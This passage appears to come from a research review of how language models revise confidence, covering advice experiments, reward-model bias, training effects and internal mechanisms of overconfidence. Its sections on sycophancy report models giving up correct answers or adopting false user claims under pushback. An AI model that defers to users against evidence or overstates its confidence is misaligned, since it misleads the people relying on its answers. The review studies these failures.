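Suppose that w is 0.5 and that the model also treats advice as twice as strong as it is. If the model is 80% sure, its odds are 4 to 1, and the discount cuts them to 2 to 1. Advice with 70% accuracy should multiply or divide the odds by 7/3, but this model uses 14/3. When the adviser agrees, the two errors cancel, and the odds become 2 × 14/3 = 28/3, or about 90%, as Bayes' rule gives. When the adviser disagrees, the errors compound, and the odds become 2 ÷ 14/3 = 3/7, or 30%, while Bayes' rule gives 63%. A model that misjudges all advice in the same way can therefore seem to misjudge only criticism.

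The same two numbers give switching thresholds of 80%, 90% and 96%, close to Gemma's 77%, 92% and 96%. Neither study includes this calculation, and matching three thresholds with two adjustable numbers is only suggestive. But the match shows the asymmetry doesn't require a special response to being contradicted.

Seeing its own first answer raises the model's confidence in that answer, while opposing advice lowers it too far. The model therefore appears to change its answer too rarely when the prompt contains only that answer, and changes it too readily when the prompt contains only the opposing advice. When the prompt contains both, the errors partly cancel, so good average calibration after criticism can hide two large errors. This cancellation is why Gemma ended only 9 points above the ideal in that condition.

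### Other subjects and other models

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether these tendencies were specific to latitudes by fitting a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option factual questions. The statistical model predicted Gemma's final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible, and it worked best with separate weights for opposing and supporting advice. It then closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems. The pattern extends to other subjects, at least for Gemma and similar prompts.

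Results for other models are less complete. The table shows how often these models changed their answers under opposing advice and how far their final confidence was from the ideal.

| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed under opposing advice, answer hidden | 73.8% | 87.9% | 81.8% |
| Changed under opposing advice, answer shown | 39.2% | 83.8% | 36.2% |
| No advice, answer hidden (points) | −8 | −15 | – |
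| No advice, answer shown (points) | +14 | +14 | – |
| Opposing advice, answer hidden (points) | −34 | −31 | – |
| Opposing advice, answer shown (points) | +1 | −25 | – |

GPT-4o's confidence was already 15 points too low in the baseline condition, so about half of its apparent underconfidence after opposing advice may not come from the advice. The temperature correction was based on first answers and may have suited the second prompt poorly. GPT-4o also changed its answer after criticism almost as often when it could see that answer as when it couldn't, so showing a model its answer doesn't always make it less likely to change it.

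The researchers could not obtain o1-preview's token probabilities, and they tested it on only 150 questions per condition. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%), so it was apparently not following the advice. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

### Giving up right answers under pressure

Users tell a model that it is wrong or ask whether it is sure, but they rarely state their own accuracy as a percentage. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model becomes less accurate by deferring to a user. They usually measure it by challenging the model's correct answers and counting how many it abandons.

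A test that includes only initially correct answers counts every switch as a failure, even when switching is sensible. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees, the model should switch, even though it will sometimes lose a correct answer. The test is more convincing when the pushback contains no information. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and between 15% and 34% when given false counter-claims.

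Some of these changes would happen without any pushback. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing pushback with a neutral remark. Huang and Cai gave one partly trained model its initial answers, and it abandoned them 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone.

Pushback can also correct mistakes, so its overall effect depends on how many it corrects. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that pushback led two very small models to change about 42% of their right answers to wrong ones, but to correct only about 13% of their wrong answers. At those rates, challenging every answer lowers accuracy if more than about 24% of the model's first answers were right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because finding a right answer is harder than abandoning one.

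### Flattery or evidence

If models accept false claims to win the user's approval, they should do so less often when the claims come from someone else or the user cannot see the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested both predictions on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They took questions the models could answer and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models followed experts, textbooks and tool results more often than the user, and they followed a source more often when its stated accuracy in the prompt was higher. A user's false belief had about the same effect whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

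These results make flattery an unlikely explanation for most of the deference on factual questions. The user's claims still carry some extra weight, since an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party.

Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from credible sources, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. *BASIL* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing models' changes of belief with Bayes' rule. It found that deferring to users did the most harm in models that already changed their beliefs too much, and that some models changed their beliefs too little.

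### Uncertainty and the ability to check

A reasoner should be more willing to change its answer when it is less sure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times, then suggested a wrong answer drawn at random from the remaining distractors. On economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time when their earlier answers were all the same and 37.6% when those answers varied. On business questions, the figures were 16.2% and 29.9%.

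When a model had given the same answer in every sample, switching to the user's suggestion was probably a mistake in many cases, because a random wrong option from a user with no stated expertise is poor evidence. But Guo and colleagues go too far in calling such switches "pure sycophancy", since a model can repeat the same misconception in every sample.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the ability to check a claim. Eight current models, with extended reasoning switched off, answered questions while a user pushed a wrong answer three times. The models almost never gave way on well-known facts (1.3%). For logic puzzles, the researchers asked two questions about the same set of clues. In one, a single clue ruled out the user's answer, while in the other, the model had to combine at least four clues to rule it out. The models adopted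 the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations about the single-clue questions and 29.7% of those about the questions that required combining clues.

Most of these concessions came on questions the model could not reliably answer. On the harder puzzle questions, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they could not. Following a confident user is less clearly a mistake in the second case, although the user offered no argument. Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments worked no better than plain repetition.

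In just 1 of 80 conversations, Sonnet 5 gave up a puzzle answer it could reliably reach, but it often followed false claims in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. The format may explain much of the difference. Shapira and colleagues asked for only the letter of an option, whereas the puzzle replies left room to check the claim, and models that resisted often quoted the clue that contradicted it. Models can still adopt answers they are able to recognize as wrong. On one set of logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them separately.

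Newer models seem to resist pressure better. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models and found that more capable ones yielded less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.65. Extended reasoning had a larger effect in the two models that Yang and colleagues tested with it. On the harder puzzle questions, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the user's wrong answer in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations, respectively, without extended reasoning. At the maximum reasoning setting, they never did, and they solved nearly all the questions. Reasoning helped less when there was no answer to check. Luna still approved of a personal decision about 90% of the time when users pressed for approval.

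## Longer runs of evidence

A single contradiction from an adviser tests only one revision of a model's confidence. In a long conversation or research task, a model has to revise its confidence many times, and small errors can accumulate. The evidence may come from the model's own performance or reasoning, facts in the prompt, or an opponent's moves. Some studies of these kinds of evidence have found that models revise too little, and others that they revise too much.

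### Estimating a score before and after a test

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and chatbots predict their scores on a test, take it, and then estimate how they had done. The tests covered American football results, Academy Award winners, trivia and a drawing game. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society interview, Cash says they chose trivia questions whose answers the models could not look up.

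In the drawing game, 164 people guessed what 25 sketches showed, with 15 seconds for each. The first five were practice, and people learned the right answers. They then predicted their score on the other 20 and rated the chance that each guess was right. They received no further feedback before estimating their total.

Only the people lowered their estimates after doing badly. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, reports that people and models both tended to start out overconfident. Cash gives the example of a person who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16. The models, if anything, became more overconfident. In the worst case, Gemini on average predicted that it would recognise 10.03 of the 20 sketches, recognised 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.40.

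By the martingale property, a calibrated person's estimate should not fall on average. People's estimates did fall, which shows that their predictions had been too high. The drop corrected part of that error, whereas Gemini's estimate rose, which made its error larger.

Neither the people nor the models learned their scores, so the only new evidence was the experience of taking the test. Oppenheimer suggests that people notice which items felt hard and that models lack this cue. The existing data could test this, because both groups also gave a confidence figure for every item. A model whose 20 figures average 50% should estimate that it got 10 right. If its estimate is much higher, the estimate doesn't reflect the doubts it reported on individual items.

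The rise also fits the earlier finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. By the time a model estimates its total, the conversation contains 20 of its own answers. Xu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o estimated a much higher score for itself on hard questions when it had answered them first.

Gemini's result is too extreme to represent models in general, since ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5 of the 20 sketches, about as many as people did. The pattern also varied between tests. A preliminary poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), also titled *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, reported that ChatGPT was well calibrated on football predictions and that people were slightly underconfident. The researchers used free versions of the chatbots over two years, and those versions are now old.

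### Reasoning when nothing new arrives

He and colleagues applied their regression test to models reasoning step by step about three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. A positive slope in this test indicates belief entrenchment.

The researchers also tried two added instructions, one for the model to consider that it might be wrong and one for it to argue only for its existing belief. The averages in the table come from the six models' individual slopes.

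| Slope per reasoning step | Forecasts | Contested opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| Average, no added instruction | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
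| Average, told to be critical | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Average, told to defend its belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

Across all models and instructions, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. Each slope applies to a single step, so even a small one can add up over several. If the slope stays the same and beliefs of 50% don't move on average, five steps at 0.037, the overall average for forecasts, would take a belief from 80% to 86%. Five steps at 0.10 would take it to 98%. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, had the lowest slopes on contested opinions and paper review.

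He and colleagues used the instruction to defend a belief partly to check their method, since it should produce strong entrenchment. The instruction doubled the average slope on forecasts, but in paper review it gave three of the six models negative slopes. The paper reports an average of 0.086 for paper review over all three instructions, which seems to count these negative slopes as positive. The average is 0.057 when they are counted as negative.

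The effect of debate also depends on the subject. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, slopes averaged −0.01 on forecasts, 0.07 on contested opinions and 0.14 in paper review. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but the paper-review slopes suggest the opposite. The debate slopes are not strictly comparable with those from ordinary reasoning, because a step in a debate may contain more argument.

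### What the slopes measure

The beliefs in this study come from a judge model, usually GPT-4o, which receives all the reasoning steps at once. In a single reply, it gives its own probability, "as an independent third-party observer", before the first step and after each step. The slope therefore measures how the reasoning changes the judge's probability, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the reasoning.

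Suppose GPT-4o gives an event a 70% chance, then raises its estimate to 75% after reading an argument that the event will happen, written by another model trained on similar text. Repeated over many questions, this produces a positive slope even if the other model's text favours its answer as strongly in the first sentence as in the last. The study's checks don't rule this out. Three other judge models agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78, but they and the human raters followed the same instructions. Their agreement shows that different readers find the same passages persuasive.

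A second difficulty is that no outside evidence arrives while a model reasons. A reasoner with unlimited time would draw every conclusion at the start and never change its belief, but a real one can discover something by working through a problem, so some change is legitimate. A positive slope doesn't show whether the first belief or the last one is wrong. If events that a model first puts at 60% happen 70% of the time, reasoning that raises its forecast to 70% produces both a positive slope and a better forecast.

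Accuracy can separate these cases. On forecasts, He and colleagues found that setups with slopes near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, while those with slopes around 0.04 scored above it, which is worse. This suggests that the movement hurt accuracy, but the comparison cannot establish the cause. An instruction to argue one side could separately raise the slope and worsen the forecast. The forecasts were also close to guesswork, so almost any move away from 50% was likely to hurt. On subjects that a model knows more about, the same slope might do less harm or none.

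For paper review, a figure caption in the paper reports a link to lower accuracy in every setup, but the limitations section says no such link was shown. He and colleagues also found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly towards the right answer on average. The slopes are decent evidence that step-by-step arguments tend to reinforce an initial leaning, but weaker evidence that the models' own confidence grows without justification.

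### Facts that defeat a conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) puts the evidence in the prompt and uses fixed rules to determine the right answer after each new fact. A conversation might include the facts that a Zibber is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium and that titanium objects are generally heavy. The model is then asked whether the Zibber is heavy, and it answers yes, no or unknown. Further facts arrive one at a time, and the model answers again after each. The invented names prevent the model from relying on what it learned about real objects in training.

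The main comparison covers cases where the model has just answered yes and the next fact either supports or weakens that conclusion. Some conversations use chains of general rules, as in the example. Others use trees of categories, where members inherit a category's properties unless a fact blocks them. The first three columns of figures below are for chains of rules, where the model also had to say whether each fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

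| Model | Right answer after a supporting fact | Right answer after a weakening fact | Labelled the weakening fact correctly | Right answer after a weakening fact, category trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 90.8% |
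| Gemma 4 12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.1 almost never revised correctly on chains of rules but did so 71% of the time on category trees, so its failure depends on the kind of problem. Gemma 4 12B showed the opposite pattern, with little bias on chains and more on trees. Extended reasoning nearly removed the bias in Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, revised correctly only 20% of the time on chains.

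GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the weakening facts correctly, yet usually failed to give the right answer about the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern "know-but-don't-output". However, the models answered the question about the conclusion before they labelled the fact. When the researchers reversed the order for six models, correct labelling fell in five, for example from 97% to 26% in Gemma 4 31B and from 80% to 41% in Qwen3-32B. The bias towards supporting facts remained about the same or grew. The labels are therefore weak evidence that a model recognised that the fact weakened the conclusion before it answered. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the two clearest examples of the pattern, were not among the six.

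A model can label a fact as weakening a conclusion and still keep the conclusion without contradicting itself, if it uses "weaken" in the ordinary sense. For example, a fact that lowers a probability from 95% to 75% weakens the conclusion, but "yes" is still the best answer.

Sadhu and colleagues describe the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no". If the new fact is that the Zibber is not heavy, "no" is the only answer that makes sense. But if the new fact is that the Zibber is not made of titanium, it removes the only reason to think the Zibber is heavy without giving any reason to think it isn't. Many people would then answer "unknown". Where the rules treat such cases as a "no", a model that changed its answer to "unknown" gets the same mark as one that kept "yes".

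The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two responses, but another measure suggests that the difference matters. In runs of questions where the correct answer changed between start and finish, GPT-5.1 ended on its first answer 43% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 2%. The comparison is loose because these runs include changes in every direction, but GPT-5-mini's failures don't seem to come simply from sticking to its first answer. GPT-5.1's score of 3.5% is strong evidence that it did not apply the rules, but weaker evidence that it stuck to its conclusions.

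Some models in the same experiment changed their answers too readily. On category trees, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer after about a third of the irrelevant facts, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.1.

### An opponent's moves

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, knew how informative each observation was, so they could measure whether a model's revision was the right size. Answers of yes, no or unknown cannot show this. In their simplest game, a model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B. The prompt describes two types of opponent, each with fixed chances of choosing A, and the model has to infer from the moves which type it faces.

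Suppose the first type chooses A 80% of the time and the second 40%. Seeing an A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type. Seeing a B, which has chances of 20% and 60%, should divide them by three. In general, Bayes' rule gives

change in log odds = log(p₁/p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the two types would make the observed move. The researchers compared the models' actual changes with these ideal ones. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too small.

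The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and trained simple classifiers to predict the opponent's type from the models' internal activations. According to the classifier for Llama 3.1 70B, the model's updates began at about the right size and later became too small. By round 10, the correlation between the model's actual updates and the ideal ones had fallen below half its starting value. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely in the early rounds. Updates also shrank in other models and in two more complicated games, a form of poker and a game about finding a player with a hidden identity.

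Some of this shrinkage may occur near the ends of the probability scale. In the example, ten rounds against the first type would typically bring the odds to about 28 to 1, or 97%. Another A should double them to 56 to 1, which is only 98%. A classifier that rarely produces extreme probabilities would barely change and so appear to update too little, although the practical loss is tiny. Random reading errors are less of a concern because they would lower the correlation but would not bring the slope below 1 on average.

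Models often failed to use accurate beliefs contained in their activations. Choosing the best move based on those beliefs would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. A poor decision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model misread the evidence.

### Hearsay and the way of asking

The same fact can change a model's confidence by different amounts depending on how the prompt presents it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene, a statement about it and a new fact that human annotators had labelled as strengthening or weakening the statement. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so with a water-splashing festival nearby. The prompt introduced the fact either as "something else you learned" or with the words "Someone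 said that". Separate prompts asked for the statement's probability with and without the fact.

Jhang also compared asking the model for a single probability with asking it for five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. The table shows how many points the probabilities moved in the labelled direction, and how many single answers and averages were extreme (5% or less, or 95% or more).

| Model | Stated as fact | "Someone said" | Stated as fact, five estimates | Extreme answers, single | Extreme answers, five estimates |
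|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 10.7 | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 42% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 25% | 14% |

All 15 model configurations in the study moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Hearsay reliably reduced the movement in 13 of them, which is reasonable because the unnamed speaker may be wrong. But hearsay also made changes in the wrong direction more common, from 9% to 12% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Simple discounting doesn't explain this, because it should shrink a change without reversing it.

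The discount was also uneven. Hearsay reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's response to strengthening facts by a tenth and to weakening facts by a third. Jhang noticed this only after seeing the results, and other models had different patterns, so it needs a separate test. If the result replicates, a study that presented all its counter-evidence as hearsay would overstate this model's resistance to counter-evidence.

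Asking for five estimates reduced extreme answers, but it also cut the movement in OLMo's probability by more than two thirds. With single answers, 29% of the facts left OLMo's probability unchanged, compared with about 1% when it gave five estimates. Some of its apparent failures to revise must therefore come from how it reports a single figure. For example, a probability that starts at 100% cannot go higher in response to supporting evidence. The five estimates also moved in the wrong direction much more often, so they were not simply more sensitive.

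Jhang does not conclude whether the models revised too much or too little, because the annotators recorded only which way a fact should count, not how much. The experiment does show that revision sizes are hard to compare across studies that elicit confidence differently.

### Too little revision and too much

Cash and colleagues, Sadhu and colleagues, and Sobotka and colleagues all found too little revision, at least in some models. The clearest evidence of too much revision comes from Kumaran and colleagues' advice experiment, where opposing advice moved Gemma 3's confidence more than twice as far as Bayes' rule allows. He and colleagues' result concerns movement without new evidence, so it fits neither category.

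One difference is whether the model can see its earlier conclusion, as it could in the score-estimation and *DERELAB* conversations. In the advice experiment, Gemma 3 lost too much confidence when its first answer was hidden and kept slightly too much when that answer was visible. The visibility of the earlier answer is the best-supported explanation because Kumaran and colleagues tested it directly. It cannot explain the shrinking updates in the opponent games, where the prompts listed only past moves and payoffs.

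The evidence also differs in how much inference it requires. A model can adopt an adviser's answer directly, but it must work out what follows from an opponent's move or a broken link in a chain of rules. Models may give too much weight to conclusions they are given and too little to those they must derive. In the opponent games, the opponent's type could be read from the larger models' activations more than 75% of the time when inferring it took one step, but less than 65% when it took two. Qwen3-32B's improvement with extended reasoning is also consistent with this explanation. But Akke and colleagues found overreaction in biochemical optimisation, where no adviser names the answer, so this cannot be the whole explanation either.

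The choice of measure also matters, because a yes-or-no test misses a revision that doesn't change the answer, and log odds can make a trivial difference near certainty look like a serious failure. The studies also used different models. A better test, which none of these studies has run, would give one model the same information either as a stated answer or as facts that imply it, and would show the model its earlier conclusion in only half the trials.

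## Training, internal mechanisms and attempts at repair

The experiments described so far changed what a model read or how it had to answer. Experiments that change the model itself, through training or by editing its internal activity, give more direct evidence about where overconfidence comes from. Most of these experiments use small open models, because researchers need access to the model's internals.

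### What each stage of training rewards

A base model learns to predict text by minimising the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. Suppose a model's preferred answer is right on 70% of a group of two-option questions that it can't tell apart. Giving that answer 90% every time produces an average loss of 0.76, while giving it 70% produces 0.61. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues generalise this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a model's probabilities for its likelier outputs were too high as a group, scaling them all down would reduce the loss, so training should remove the error. They note that the absence of this error is a weaker property than a low ECE.

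Early evidence agreed with the theory. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showing that the base model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They contrast such models with those that have had further training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites the same report and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) as showing that models tuned on human feedback tend to be overconfident, possibly because their output probabilities become more extreme.

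The later training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, a model that gives its preferred answer 70% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time receives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always giving its preferred answer raises the average to 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the token probability towards 100%, although the answer is still right only 70% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) similarly argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for being correct.

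This explains extreme token probabilities but not stated confidence, because a model that always gives the same answer could still report 70% confidence in it.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the reward model scores an answer higher when it is followed by "Confidence: 9" than by "Confidence: 2", the language model will learn to write 9 whether or not the answer is right.

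Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher rewards to answers that state high confidence. They took good and bad answers from a benchmark and made two copies of each, adding a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the answer was bad.

They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from versions trained only to imitate example answers. Ordinary reward training had mixed effects on calibration, although they report that it made calibration worse. ECE fell in nine of Llama's twelve comparisons and rose slightly in most of Mistral's. Some of Llama's improvement came from higher accuracy. On school mathematics problems with written working, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If it was overconfident throughout,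 its average confidence would have been about 98% before reward training and nearly 100% after it, so most of the overconfidence was present before reward training.

A further comparison tests the mechanism better because a quarter of its single-turn training prompts asked for confidence. The ordinary training prompts did not, so any bias in the reward model towards high stated confidence could have little effect. Llama's ECE was higher with the modified prompts than after ordinary reward training in nine of twelve comparisons. On commonsense questions with written working, ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.27, although accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.56. The effect on Mistral was smaller and less consistent. A biased reward model can evidently raise stated confidence, but in these experiments it added to overconfidence that earlier training had already produced.

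### Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing

Kalai and colleagues propose that a different incentive, the way tests are scored, encourages models to guess. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

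One proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question, give one point for a correct answer and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t.

| Threshold in the instructions | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
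| None | 0 | +0.30 |
| 25% | 1/3 | +0.07 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The arithmetic shows why a model trained to do well on such tests would answer when it should abstain. It doesn't show why the model would then claim 90% confidence, since a test that ignores stated confidence rewards "30%" and "90%" equally. The incentive discourages hedging, though, because a grader may mark a hedged answer as no answer. The argument is also theoretical, as the paper reports no experiment in which the same model is trained under both scoring rules.

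### Three kinds of training on one model

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, using the same loss used to train a base model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above their average. DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Confidence was the token probability of a label or, for open-ended questions, of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct.

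| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both, and only DPO reduced AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated model. It showed that supervised training can repair token probabilities on the tasks it covers and that more reinforcement learning mostly doesn't. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its GRPO models were about 3% more accurate than its supervised ones, but most of their confidence values stayed near 100%, as they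 had been before training.

Supervised fine-tuning also made intermediate confidence levels usable. On trivia questions, 25% of the original model's answers had confidence below 10%, and 31% had confidence below 90%, so only about 6% fell in between. A user who checked every answer below a threshold in that range would have checked nearly the same answers wherever they set it. After fine-tuning, about 82% of answers fell in that range.

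### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce high stated confidence. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly the network favoured high ratings just before it wrote the number, the researchers took the average score it gave to ratings such as 80 and 90 and subtracted the average it gave to ratings such as 10 and 20.

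To find the source of the signal, the researchers replaced a model's wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and kept the cases where the signal fell sharply. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the two versions. The most important connections ran mainly through the middle and later layers. Of more than 500,000 connections, 3,000 were enough to reproduce at least about 70% of the signal, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Within each model, about eight of the ten most important components were the same across question sets.

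A control experiment on Qwen suggests that inserting the right answer lowered confidence because it was not the answer the model had chosen. When the model had wrongly said that Henry Feilden was an architect, the researchers inserted "politician" (the right answer), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (irrelevant) in turn. Across many such cases, the signal fell by 8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively. All the answers appeared as the model's own reply, so the effect of attributing an answer to the model, described earlier, was the same for each. Whether the inserted answer was true evidently made hardly any difference to how the components responded.

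The researchers also reduced overconfidence by steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of activity while the model runs. The pattern was the average difference in the ten components' activity between the original and altered conversations. The table compares the best steering result with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy on a sample of graded answers, without changing the network.

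| Model and question set | ECE before | ECE with best steering | ECE with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 | – |
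| Qwen2.5 7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.109 | – |

These large reductions are good evidence that the components help cause high stated confidence, but not that the models could tell which of their answers were wrong. Platt scaling did better in all four comparisons, even though it cannot change how answers rank by confidence. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, but their Brier scores provide some indirect evidence. On PopQA, replacing the components' activity in Llama with a fixed average gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. Moderate steering gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so replacement, the stronger intervention, probably made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

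### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If a model's stated confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right, its internal activity may still contain information about correctness. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the network's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. The researchers fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

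Both probes worked on new questions. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, they explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. The same separation appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Two directions at right angles can still carry related information, because the network's activity along them may rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar partly addressed this problem by comparing ten directions for accuracy with ten for confidence. The two groups were about as far apart as randomly chosen groups. This makes it more likely that the model computes its stated confidence mostly separately from the information that predicts its accuracy.

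They also report that the relationship reverses when a model has to solve a problem and rate its confidence in one reply. The similarity between the two directions, measured in a slightly different way, fell from as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence to as low as −0.63 when it did both. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activity before the model had written anything, so no written reasoning could have interfered. The request to solve the problem may still have changed the activity.

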